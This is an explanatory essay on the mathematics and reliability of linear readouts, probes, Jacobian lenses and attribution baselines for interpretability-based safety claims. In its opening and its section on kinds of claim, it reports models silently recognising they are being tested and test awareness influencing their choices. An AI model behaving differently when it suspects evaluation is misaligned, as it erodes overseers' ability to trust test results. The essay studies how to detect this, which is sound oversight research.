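# When linear readouts of neural network activations can be trusted for safety claims

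## Linear readouts and the claims that rest on them

A linear readout turns the numbers inside a neural network into something a person can interpret, such as a score for deception or a ranked list of words. It multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the products. Researchers use linear readouts to study what a language model represents but does not write, and AI developers now cite the findings when they argue about whether a model is safe.

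For example, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a linear readout that let the company "catch Claude privately noticing that it's being tested", meaning that the model recognised a test but wrote nothing about it. If the readout was correct, the model's good behaviour on the test is weaker evidence about its behaviour in ordinary use.

### Activations and the residual stream

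A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models are transformers, networks that pass the tokens through a stack of layers. Each layer produces an activation at each token position, which is a vector, or ordered list of numbers, usually thousands of them.

Layers in a transformer add to the activation and do not overwrite it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying model internals, write the update at one layer as a sum:

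new activation = old activation + attention output + MLP output

The attention module brings in information from other token positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. The residual stream is the running total of the token's initial encoding and everything the layers have added so far. This suits linear readouts because a linear readout of the total equals the sum of the readouts of its parts.

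After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get a score for each token in its vocabulary, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

One step in this account, normalization, is not linear. Before the unembedding, and usually before each attention module and MLP, the model rescales the vector to a standard size. Doubling an activation therefore leaves its normalized version almost unchanged. Barez and colleagues leave normalization out of their equations, reasoning that a simple rescaling approximates it well for a fixed input. The input must be fixed because the scaling factor changes with the activation.

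### Reading along a direction

The simplest linear readout is the dot product of an activation with a direction. For example, reading the activation (2, 1) along the direction (1, −1) gives 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1. A readout with many outputs, such as one score per word, is a matrix whose rows are directions, and each output is the dot product of the activation with one row. The unembedding is a readout of this kind, which the model is built to apply only to its final activations.

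The linear representation hypothesis is that a concept can correspond to a fixed direction in activation space, that the dot product of an activation with that direction approximates how strongly the concept is present, and that adding the direction to an activation shifts the model's behaviour accordingly. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples, including features that spread across several interacting subspaces.

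Even where the hypothesis holds, a reading discards information. The activations (2, 1) and (5, 4) both give 1 along (1, −1), as does every activation whose first number exceeds its second by one. Adding one concept can also change the reading for another. If another concept has the direction (1, 0), adding one unit of it to (2, 1) gives (3, 1). The reading along (1, −1) rises from 1 to 2, although nobody has added any of the concept that (1, −1) stands for. Many researchers suspect that models represent far more concepts than an activation has numbers, an idea known as the superposition hypothesis. If they are right, the directions cannot all be perpendicular, so some concepts will affect the readings for others.

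### Fitted and derivative-based readouts

The weights have to come from somewhere, and for most readouts they come either from fitting to data or from differentiating the network.

A probe is a fitted readout. To build one for test recognition, a researcher might collect activations from prompts that describe an evaluation and from prompts that describe a real user, then train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. A cruder method uses the difference between the two groups' average activations as the direction. Fitting does not always need human labels. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) trained an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) for each layer to turn activations into scores over the vocabulary, using the model's own final prediction as the target.

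A derivative-based readout uses the network's own computation to measure how an output responds to a slight change in an activation or an input. For a single output, such as one logit, the derivatives with respect to each number in the activation form a vector called the gradient. Stacking the gradients of several outputs as rows gives the Jacobian. Saliency maps, an early use, take the gradient of an image classifier's output with respect to each pixel to show where a slight change would affect the output most. Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate the effect of replacing an activation with one from another run. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which averages Jacobians over many texts to obtain one direction per vocabulary token. Anthropic based its statement about Claude noticing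 a test on the J-lens.

The two families of readout both end in a dot product, but they measure different things. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, a commentary Anthropic commissioned on the J-lens work, illustrates the difference with the concept of basketball. A regression from an intermediate layer to the final layer gives the best guess of the final activation when the model is representing basketball, including whatever the later layers tend to compute from that concept. The Jacobian shows what the model would become more likely to say if the concept were infinitesimally stronger, a change too small to trigger that further processing.

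The slope of a line fitted to data can differ from the derivative of the underlying function. For f(x) = x², with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 2, the best-fitting line has slope 2, while the derivative, 2x, rises from 0 to 4 over that range. If the inputs ran from 0 to 10, the fitted slope would be 10, but the derivative at x = 1 would still be 2. A fitted readout therefore reflects the strengths and gaps of its data, including any accidental correlations. A derivative at a single point needs no dataset, but it describes the function only near that point.

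### The first-order approximation

Let f be the part of the network that lies above some layer, so that it takes an activation and returns logits. Let h₀ be the activation at which someone computes the Jacobian J, and let d be a change to that activation. Then

f(h₀ + d) ≈ f(h₀) + J d

The point h₀ is the linearization point. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical study of the J-lens, states the formula with its remainder, an error term that shrinks faster than the change d. The formula doesn't specify how small d must be for the error to be negligible.

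Suppose the network above the layer just multiplies the two numbers in the activation. At (2, 1) the output is 2 and the gradient is (1, 2), which means that a small increase in the first number raises the output by the same amount, while a small increase in the second raises it by twice the increase.

| Change d | Predicted output | Actual output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 2.3 | 2.31 | 0.01 |
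| (1, 1) | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| (2, 2) | 8 | 12 | 4 |

Making the change ten times larger, from (0.1, 0.1) to (1, 1), makes the error a hundred times larger.

An activation is far from the linearization point when the remainder is no longer small compared with the linear term J d. This depends on curvature as well as distance, and Yan and colleagues note that the usable radius shrinks where the function curves strongly. The function h₁ + 2h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the two numbers in the activation, has the same gradient (1, 2) and no error at any distance, because it does not curve. A transformer has many sources of curvature, including the softmax in attention, the nonlinear units in the MLPs, and normalization.

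Safety work often moves far from the linearization point, for example by deleting a concept from an activation entirely or by applying a Jacobian computed on one text to an activation from another. A lens also multiplies the Jacobian by the whole activation, whereas the first-order formula multiplies it by a small change in the activation. In the example above, the gradient times the whole activation is 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4, while the output is 2. The first-order formula gives no reason to treat that 4 as a measure of what the activation contains or contributes. It may still be informative, as lens readouts often are, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

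### Four kinds of claim

The statement that a model silently recognised a test can stand for several claims, and it has a negative counterpart that matters just as much in a safety case:

- The concept of being in a test is present in the activations.
- The concept is absent from them.
- The model uses the concept in producing its answer.
- Changing the concept would change the model's behaviour by a given amount.

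To support the claim that a concept is present, a reading must be reliably higher when the concept is there than when it is not. High probe accuracy is some evidence of this, but a flexible enough classifier can learn almost any labelling of its training examples. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend a control task, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. If a probe scores 90 percent on real labels and 85 percent on random ones, its high accuracy is very little evidence that the concept is present. A J-lens direction is not derived from labelled examples, so researchers have to test its accuracy on cases where they know the content. According to the commissioned review, the lens is likely to miss some concepts and produce various false positives, because averaging Jacobians over general text gives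 noisy directions.

A claim that a concept is absent is much harder to support, because the readout would have to detect every form in which the model might encode it. A probe can fail because the encoding is nonlinear or because its training examples were too narrow, and Barez and colleagues list inferring "not encoded" from low probe accuracy among the inappropriate uses of probing. A lens over the vocabulary can also miss concepts that take several tokens to write. Their example is "photoperiodism". If only "photo" appears in the readout, nobody can tell which concept it belongs to. This matters in practice for test recognition, because Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, found that neither probes nor the J-lens reliably recovered it in a model trained to signal it.

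An activation can also contain information that has no effect on the answer, such as a leftover from earlier processing. Anthropic compares this to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. To rule this out, researchers can change the activation and check whether the output changes. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to think of a sport, then replaced the "Soccer" pattern in its activations with an equally strong "Rugby" pattern, the model named rugby. Gradients offer partial evidence of use without an intervention, since a non-zero gradient along a direction means that a slight push along it would change the output. A zero gradient does not show that the information is unused, because the function may have levelled off (saturation) around an input that matters a great deal.

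Evidence that a model uses a concept does not show how much the concept affects its behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) makes this criticism of the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, where Anthropic reports the model's safety tests. In 43 percent of the transcripts from an automated audit, a judge found that internal readouts connected test awareness to a concrete choice the model made. According to cheema, the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behaviour, so readers cannot work out how the model would have behaved without that awareness.

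A claim about how much the output will change needs a linear map that stays accurate over the whole of the proposed change to the activation, and a derivative guarantees this only for small changes. In the multiplication example, shrinking the activation (2, 1) by 1 percent lowers the output by 0.0398, close to the 0.04 predicted from the gradient. Multiplying that prediction by 100 to forecast the effect of deleting the activation gives a fall of 4, but the output actually falls by 2.

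## How far from its starting point a derivative stays accurate

In the multiplication example, the gradient forecast a fall of 4 where the output fell by 2. Taylor's theorem limits how large such an error can be. With f, h₀, J and d as before, the error is the remainder

r(d) = f(h₀ + d) − f(h₀) − J d

and, for a smooth function, its length obeys

‖r(d)‖ ≤ ½ L ‖d‖²

Here ‖d‖ is the length of the change, and L is the greatest curvature (the size of the second derivative) on the straight line from h₀ to h₀ + d. If L stays the same, doubling the change quadruples the maximum error under the theorem. For multiplication, L is 1. The change (1, 1) has squared length 2, so the error can be at most 1, which matches the earlier table.

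L depends on the whole line, so the starting point alone is not enough to compute it. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) applies the bound to training and warns against extrapolating from a sensitivity measured at one checkpoint to a saturated response 200 steps later.

### Small gradients with large effects

The function min(x, 1) equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 its gradient is 0, so a linear approximation predicts that changing x will not change the output. But moving x to 0 lowers the output by 1. In this simple case of saturation, the gradient assigns no importance to the function's only input. The softmax in attention can saturate in a similar way when nearly all its weight is on one token.

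Higher derivatives do not help here, since they are also all 0 at x = 2. In *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) expand language models into Taylor terms of any chosen order. They note that the remainders generally do not vanish as the order rises, although they were often small in the experiments.

Normalization produces a milder version of the problem. Rescaling the vector (x, 1) to length 1 turns its first coordinate into x / √(x² + 1). At x = 3, this coordinate is 0.949 and its derivative is 0.0316. The table compares the coordinate's predicted and actual fall as x moves away from 3.

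| New value of x | Predicted fall | Actual fall | Actual ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 0.0032 | 0.0033 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 0.032 | 0.054 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 0.063 | 0.242 | 3.8 |
| 0 | 0.095 | 0.949 | 10 |

For complete removal, the last column is always x² + 1. At x = 10 the gradient understates the effect by a factor of 101, while at x = 0.1 it is almost right. The gradient is therefore least accurate when one direction makes up most of the activation's length. Normalization barely reduces the forecast's accuracy for a direction that contributes only a small part.

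The example also shows why curvature at the starting point is a poor guide to the error of removal. The curvature at x = 3 is only 0.028, and if it stayed constant, the error would be about 0.13. But it rises to 0.86 near x = 0.5, and the true error is 0.85. Taylor's bound uses the higher curvature and gives an upper limit of 3.9 on the error, which is correct but too loose to serve as an estimate.

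### Measuring the error in a language model

In practice, researchers measure the error directly. They choose a direction, compute the predicted change J d for a small step, run the model with the altered activation, and compare the predicted change with the actual one. They repeat this with larger steps until the two no longer agree. Software can compute J d without building the full Jacobian, so the extra computation is modest.

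*Transformer Field Theory* (2026) plots measured changes against gradient predictions, pooling many layers, positions, directions and step sizes. The pooled plot shows whether the predictions are accurate overall, but a good overall fit can hide directions where they fail. A safety claim about one direction therefore needs a separate plot for that direction.

Experiments that change a model's weights, rather than its activations, show how soon a linear approximation can fail. In *Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026), the gradient closely predicted the change in a target logit up to a step size of 0.01, but failed to at 0.1. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) used a more forgiving criterion, whether the approximation predicts the top token. At the scale of the paper's main experiments, it reproduced 89.7 percent of the changes in the top token, and agreement fell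 as the perturbations grew. Neither paper's perturbation sizes carry over to activations, which have different units.

The strongest case for linearity in activation space comes from research on steering, or altering activations to change a model's behaviour. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, compared 50 Jacobians from different inputs at each layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. They scored how well the dominant directions of two Jacobians line up, with 1 for a perfect match. The score was about 0.8 in early and late layers and lower in between. In the middle layers, it was only around 0.5 even for prompts on a single subject. An averaged map such as the J-lens may therefore approximate individual Jacobians better at some layers than at others.

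Skifstad and colleagues also estimated L at each layer by taking the largest value of 2‖r‖ / ‖d‖² across a set of runs. This quantity is the curvature that would account for the error observed in a run. An error bound built from these estimates held at every layer in ten test runs. The true maximum may be larger than the largest value in the sample, so this result is evidence about typical inputs but doesn't guarantee that the bound holds for unusual ones.

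One steering method cut the share of Gemma-2-2B outputs that were toxic from 4.16 to 0.18 percent. Each Jacobian in the method spans one layer, and the controller measures the actual activation at every layer and corrects for the error so far. A readout that uses one Jacobian to span many layers has no such correction, so the method's success does not mean that a single Jacobian can predict the effect of a large edit.

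### One linear map for each kind of fact

In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) tested Jacobians over a much longer stretch of the network. They asked whether a linear map could replace most of the computation a model uses to recall a fact, such as that Miles Davis plays the trumpet. Their dataset held more than 10,000 facts covering 47 relations, including "plays the instrument" and "has the capital city". Most of their results are for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters.

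For each relation, "Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models" takes the activation s at the last token of the subject's name, in an intermediate layer, and the final activation from which the model predicts its answer. The paper computes the Jacobian of the final activation with respect to s for eight example subjects. It averages the eight Jacobians to get a matrix W, and the constant terms of the eight linear approximations to get a vector b. It then applies the map W s + b to new subjects and measures faithfulness, the fraction of cases in which the map's top token matches the model's.

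The map matched the model for a majority of subjects in 48 percent of the relations, and it did better than a linear regression on the same eight examples. Every linear method tested did poorly on some other relations. For the relation between companies and their chief executives, none exceeded 6 percent, although GPT-J named 69 chief executives correctly.

To get even these results, Hernandez and colleagues had to multiply W by a constant, β, because W consistently underestimated how much the output changes from one subject to another. They set β at 2.25 for GPT-J.

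| β | Average faithfulness across relations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17% |
| 1 (the unscaled Jacobian) | 43% |
| 2.25 | 59% |
| 5 | 52% |

With β = 0 the map gives the same answer for every subject, so 17 percent is the score for ignoring the subject. To measure the shortfall, the team compared the actual difference between the outputs for two subjects with the difference W predicts. The actual difference was 2.5 times as large as predicted for athletes and their sports, 4.2 times for countries and their capitals, and 4.3 times for names and birthplaces. The actual difference equals the integral of the local slope along the path between the two activations, which is also the basis of the attribution method integrated gradients. The slopes along the path must therefore have been steeper, on average, than those at the example subjects.

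Hernandez and colleagues point to normalization as one reason a Jacobian may get the direction of a change right but its size wrong. Their editing experiment fits that explanation. They inverted the map to find a change to s that should make the model give a different answer, such as "guitar" for Miles Davis. The edits worked in 81 percent of cases on average, but only after the team made them larger than the scaled map implied. The team also chose the layer and other settings to make the edits succeed.

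Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, explain β by writing the scaled map as

average of f(sᵢ) + β × average of Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)

where the sᵢ are the example subjects. Only the second term depends on the new subject. Without scaling, the first term dominates and the map gives much the same answer for everyone. The two explanations are compatible, because slopes that are too shallow make the second term too small.

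Rohweder and colleagues found the same spread between relations in OLMo-3-7B, a more recent open model, with 87.5 percent faithfulness for capital cities and 7.5 percent for people's fathers. They chose β and the layer separately for each relation, using the same subjects they then scored, so these figures may be somewhat too high. They could also predict which relations a linear map would work for, using a readout that had no access to the relation. Its score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness across 28 relations. They conclude that whether a linear map works depends largely on what the subject's activation already contains.

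Choosing β requires known answers, which is a problem for safety work. Hernandez and colleagues could check their map against GPT-J's outputs about Miles Davis. Someone who uses a Jacobian to estimate how much a hidden goal affects a model has no known answers to calibrate against, and an uncalibrated estimate could be several times too small.

A low score is also weak evidence that the information is missing. According to *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), Hernandez and colleagues failed to find a linear encoding of the answers' output embeddings (the answer tokens' vectors in the unembedding) because they relied on Jacobians from a few examples. Maps fitted to more data with a different training objective did find one. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) used a cruder map, which dropped the constant b and multiplied the average Jacobian by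 the whole activation, as a lens does. This worked nearly as well as the full map for relations between word forms in GPT-J and Llama-7b.

### Plateaus and sudden switches

Other experiments measure the output along the whole path from one activation to another. In *Interim research report*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) took an activation from near the start of the network in OpenAI's early model GPT-2 small, at the last token of a ten-token text. They rotated it towards random directions while keeping its length fixed. The model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, which moved the activation by 68 percent of its length. They call this flat zone an activation plateau, and found none for randomly generated activations.

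Heimersheim and Mendel caution that the result may have a trivial explanation, since most of the altered activations are unlike anything the model normally produces. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) used real activations at both ends of the path. They ran pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was" followed by "very" or "in". They then moved the activation after the first layer from one prompt's value to the other's in 50 steps. For dissimilar prompts like these, the output hardly changed at first, then changed abruptly, then hardly changed again. When the prompts were close in meaning ("a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust"), the smallest model's output changed at a nearly constant rate.

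A Jacobian computed at one end of the first path would predict almost none of the change. Applying a Jacobian computed on one text to an activation from another risks the same error. Only a test perturbation as large as the change the claim describes can expose the error, because on a plateau a small perturbation produces almost no change, just as the gradient predicts.

Janiak and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts on OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The switch was sharper in larger models and sharpened during training, while untrained models gave nearly straight lines. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) reports that small linear models capture local behaviour increasingly well as language models grow, which seems to conflict with this result. Both trends can hold if larger networks are more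 regular within a region and steeper at its boundary. In that case, a good local fit in a large model is no reason to trust a Jacobian over longer distances.

The plateaus seem to come from the MLPs. In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) repeated the interpolation in GPT-2 Large while freezing some components' outputs. Freezing the attention outputs made little difference, but freezing the MLP outputs removed the plateaus entirely. A version of the model without normalization had almost the same plateaus, so removing normalization would not make gradients safe to extrapolate. The MLPs' Jacobians were small on the plateaus and spiked at the boundary. These low slopes may explain part of the shortfall that Hernandez and colleagues corrected with β, since they took their Jacobians at real activations, where slopes tend to be low.

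How far an activation can move before the output switches also depends on the direction. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) found plateaus in six newer models, including Gemma-2-9B. Janiak and colleagues had named Gemma as an exception. The 2026 paper used matched prompts to build directions for concepts such as gender and wealth, then measured how far an activation had to rotate along each one to leave the plateau. By one measure of the change in output, the most responsive directions were about 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive. Activations also left the plateau sooner along single-concept directions than along mixtures of two, but the effect was modest. The average fit implies that an activation has to move about 5 percent further along an even mixture of two equally sensitive concepts. A safe distance measured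 along random directions may therefore be too large for the concept in a safety claim.

### A linear map that is exact at one input

In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, James Golden builds a linear map that appears to escape these errors. It reconstructs the final activation of models with up to 14 billion parameters with a relative error below 10⁻¹³. The method works because each nonlinear step in these models has the form A(x) x, where the matrix A(x) depends on the input x. Golden runs the model on a text, freezes every A(x) at its value from that run, and differentiates the model with those matrices held fixed. The result, called the detached Jacobian, is one matrix for each input token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding (the vector that enters the first layer) and adding the products gives the model's output.

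Normalization shows how a frozen map can be exact at its starting point and wrong elsewhere. For the vector (3, 1), normalization divides both coordinates by √10, so the frozen map multiplies by 0.316. This gives the correct output, (0.949, 0.316), whereas the ordinary derivative of the first output coordinate with respect to the first input coordinate is only 0.0316. If the input changes to (0, 1), the correct output is (0, 1), because removing the first coordinate also changes the scaling of the second. The frozen map still multiplies by 0.316 and gives (0, 0.316).

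A linear map can easily be exact at one input. For f(x) = x² at x = 3, multiplying by 3 gives the correct output of 9, but at x = 4 the same multiplier gives 12, while the function equals 16. For any non-zero input vector, infinitely many matrices turn it into a given output. The small error in Golden's result confirms that the algebra and the code are correct, and the remaining error is rounding. An earlier version, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025), reported errors of about 10⁻⁶ with 32-bit numbers and 10⁻³ with 16-bit numbers, so the error depends on the precision of the arithmetic.

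Golden states that the detached Jacobian is accurate only at the input that produced it and would be extremely different a short distance away. The later version therefore describes the models as "pointwise linear". Golden adds that this matters less than it might seem, because real inputs are sequences of tokens and never fall in the gaps between token embeddings. That is a fair reply when explaining one output on one text, but it doesn't justify editing an intermediate activation or applying the matrix to another text.

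Golden argues that the matrices are informative about the input text. They contain the attention weights and other values that the model used, unlike an arbitrary matrix that happens to fit. Computing them requires no training, and a few directions account for most of each matrix. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", translating those directions into words gives "bridge", "highway" and "exit" in the later layers of Qwen 3 14B.

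In a pilot experiment, Golden also took the matrix for the phrase "The Golden Gate" at an intermediate layer, applied it to the embeddings of other prompts, and mixed the result into their activations. Qwen 3 8B then completed "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. Llama 3.1 8B, given a sentence about Arizona, mentioned a hiking trail called the "Bright Golden Gate Bridge". The matrix evidently carries some meaning from one text to another, but the only evidence for this is three printed examples, and the error of 10⁻¹³ doesn't measure it.

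## Choosing the baseline for an attribution

A function can saturate, as min(x, 1) does at x = 2, where its gradient is 0. Researchers studying image classifiers dealt with this problem by comparing the input with a reference point, called the baseline. An attribution method divides the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline among the input's features, which may be the pixels of an image, the tokens of a text or the numbers in an activation.

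DeepLIFT, an early method by Shrikumar and colleagues, runs the network on both the input and the baseline and passes the difference in output back through the layers. At each unit, it replaces the derivative with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. For min(x, 1) with an input of 2 and a baseline of 0, this ratio is 1/2. Multiplying it by the change in x gives an attribution of 1.

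Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that the chain rule does not hold for DeepLIFT's ratios, so two networks with identical outputs for every input can get different attributions. In their example, both networks compute max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 1) for non-negative inputs, but the first subtracts the 1 before its first nonlinear unit and the second subtracts it after. At (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), DeepLIFT attributes 2 to x₁ and −1 to x₂ in the first network, and 1.5 and −0.5 in the second.

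### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients, which uses true derivatives but takes them along the whole straight line from the baseline to the input. For an input x, a baseline x′ and a function f, the attribution to feature i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average slope along the line between them, and the factor in front is the feature's change from baseline to input. For min(x, 1) with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. The average slope is 0.5, so the attribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1.

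The attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because adding up the output's rate of change along a path gives the total change. In the earlier multiplication example, integrated gradients from (0, 0) assigns 1 to each number in the activation (2, 1). These add up to the output of 2, whereas the gradient times the activation gave a total of 4.

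Setting either number to 0 still lowers the product by 2, not by its attribution of 1, because the product is 0 whenever either number is 0. Completeness guarantees the sum of the attributions, but how that sum is divided among interacting features depends on the method. When only one feature differs from the baseline, it receives the whole sum, so the difference in output between two ordinary runs of the model, one on the input and one on the baseline, gives the same answer as the integral.

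Software replaces the integral with an average over a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum of the attributions within 5 percent of f(x) − f(x′), but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was highly nonlinear. They recommend checking the sum against this difference and adding points if the two disagree. In the min(x, 1) example, five evenly spaced points ending at the input give 0.8 instead of 1, and 25 points give 0.96. The check matters for language models because their output can stay flat for most of the path and then change abruptly, and widely spaced points can miss the change. The check can pass with any baseline, so it shows only that the arithmetic is accurate.

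### What the axioms settle

The case for integrated gradients rests on axioms, or properties that its inventors argue any attribution should have:

- **Sensitivity:** if the input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient violates this at x = 2.
- **Dummy:** a feature that the function does not depend on gets zero.
- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions.
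- **Linearity:** the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of their separate attributions.
- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the output difference.
- **Symmetry:** two features that play interchangeable roles, and have equal values in both the input and the baseline, get equal attributions.

Many methods satisfy the first five axioms by integrating gradients along some path from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single path that also preserves symmetry. Averaging over several paths allows other solutions, including the Shapley value from game theory, which adds the features one at a time and averages over every order. The two methods can disagree. If the function is min(x₁, x₂), the input is (1, 3) and the baseline is (0, 0), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while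 the Shapley method gives half to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of the mathematics, notes that every proof of uniqueness fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The axioms also take the baseline as given. Completeness holds for any baseline, so satisfying the axioms doesn't show that the chosen baseline is suitable.

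### The baseline as part of the question

The attribution for min(x, 1) at x = 2 changes with the baseline:

| Baseline | Attribution | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | How much does x add, compared with having none of it? |
| 1 | 0 | Does the amount of x above 1 make a difference? |
| 3 | 0 | Is the output different from what it would be at 3? |

All three attributions are correct. If x were the strength of a deception feature, a report that its attribution was 0 would be meaningless without the baseline. A reader could wrongly conclude that the feature played no part, when the measurement showed only that the feature was already more than strong enough to have its full effect.

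Sundararajan and colleagues advised choosing a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black image. A near-zero output is not enough by itself, because an attacker can slightly alter a picture of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero, and attributions measured from that picture would partly reflect the alteration. For text, they recommended setting every token's embedding to zero. They acknowledged that this is not a valid input, but argued that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so a zero embedding is the natural limit for an unimportant word.

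A zero baseline can hide the most important feature of an input. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a medical model that has learned that low blood sugar is dangerous. For a patient with a blood sugar of 0, a zero baseline makes the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ equal to 0, so a fatal reading gets no attribution. Similarly, a baseline image of any constant colour gives no attribution to pixels of that colour, so a black baseline ignores the black parts of a killer whale.

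The alternatives that Sturmfels and colleagues compare also have problems. The image furthest from the original in pixel values avoids the blind spot, but it represents missing information poorly because it still contains a lot of information about the original. A blurred copy is an intuitive way to remove detail, but it biases the attribution towards pixels that differ from their neighbours. Random noise can match the input at some pixels by chance.

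The mean of the data is another common baseline, but it may describe a state that never occurs. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) raises this concern about models of physical systems. Similarly, an average activation may not resemble any activation the model produces.

Expected gradients, a method by Erion and colleagues, replaces the single baseline with a distribution, usually the training data. It computes integrated gradients from many sampled baselines and averages the results. The attributions then add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baselines. This removes the dependence on one arbitrary reference but requires more samples to reach the same numerical accuracy. Averaging can also cancel real effects. For the function f(x) = x at x = 2, a baseline of 1 gives an attribution of 1 and a baseline of 3 gives −1, so weighting the two equally gives 0, even though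 the output depends only on x.

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* describes an explicit baseline as a possible advantage, since it makes the question clear. On this view, attributions should be expected to differ between baselines because they correspond to different questions, and the mistake is to report an attribution without its baseline.

A safety claim usually determines which baseline to use. Suppose someone claims that a model refused a request because it recognised a test. A suitable baseline is a matched counterfactual, the same prompt with the signs of a test replaced by signs of ordinary use. The attributions then divide up the difference those signs made. If the baseline were an average over unrelated texts, the attributions would also cover the topic, the language and the request itself. However, a matched baseline gives zero attribution to anything the two prompts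 share, including parts of the request that were necessary for the refusal. It also can't separate test recognition from other differences between the prompts, so those differences should be kept as small as possible.

### Randomization and retraining tests

An attribution may look plausible but depend little on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by destroying what a network had learned and seeing whether its saliency maps changed. They first replaced the weights of the image classifier Inception v3 with random values, block by block, starting from the output. They also trained small networks on shuffled labels until training accuracy exceeded 95 percent, which was possible only by memorizing examples. A map that stays the same in either case cannot explain what the original network learned.

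Plain gradient maps changed when the network's weights were randomized, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a popular method that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same maps as before. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model.

Integrated gradients gave mixed results. After Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks, a bird was still visible in the map, and the ranking of pixels by absolute attribution stayed similar. When they kept the signs, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. The results differ because integrated gradients multiplies the gradients by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. With a black baseline, this factor is the image itself, so even random gradients produce a noisy copy of the image. A lens also multiplies a Jacobian by the whole activation,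 so we should be just as suspicious of a word list that looks meaningful until someone has repeated the readout with a randomized network.

The test drew several objections. *A Note about* (2018), Sundararajan and Taly's reply to an earlier version of the work, printed the sum of the raw attributions under each map. This sum tracks the difference between the network's output for the image and its output for a black image, which a map rescaled for display does not show. Adebayo and colleagues accepted that their rescaling hides this property but maintained that it would not affect how people perceive the pictures.

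Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, questioned the choice of images. A handwritten digit in the MNIST dataset is the only object in its picture, so a method might highlight it for both a trained network and an untrained one, and we could learn nothing about the method from that similarity. They built tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of the picture. In one, each image paired an object from one group, such as an espresso, with an object from another, such as a baboon, and the label depended only on the first group. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the untrained ones, so it passed the test it had failed before.

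Sturmfels and colleagues constructed the opposite case by scattering noise over MNIST images, with the brightness of the noise encoding the digit. The attributions of a network with over 99 percent accuracy then looked like those of a random network. The check therefore can't prove that a method ignores the model when the maps are similar, or that the method is accurate when they differ. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that it may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. It still takes little compute and can reveal a readout that hardly depends on the trained model, provided that the correct answers for the test cases differ between the trained model and a random one.

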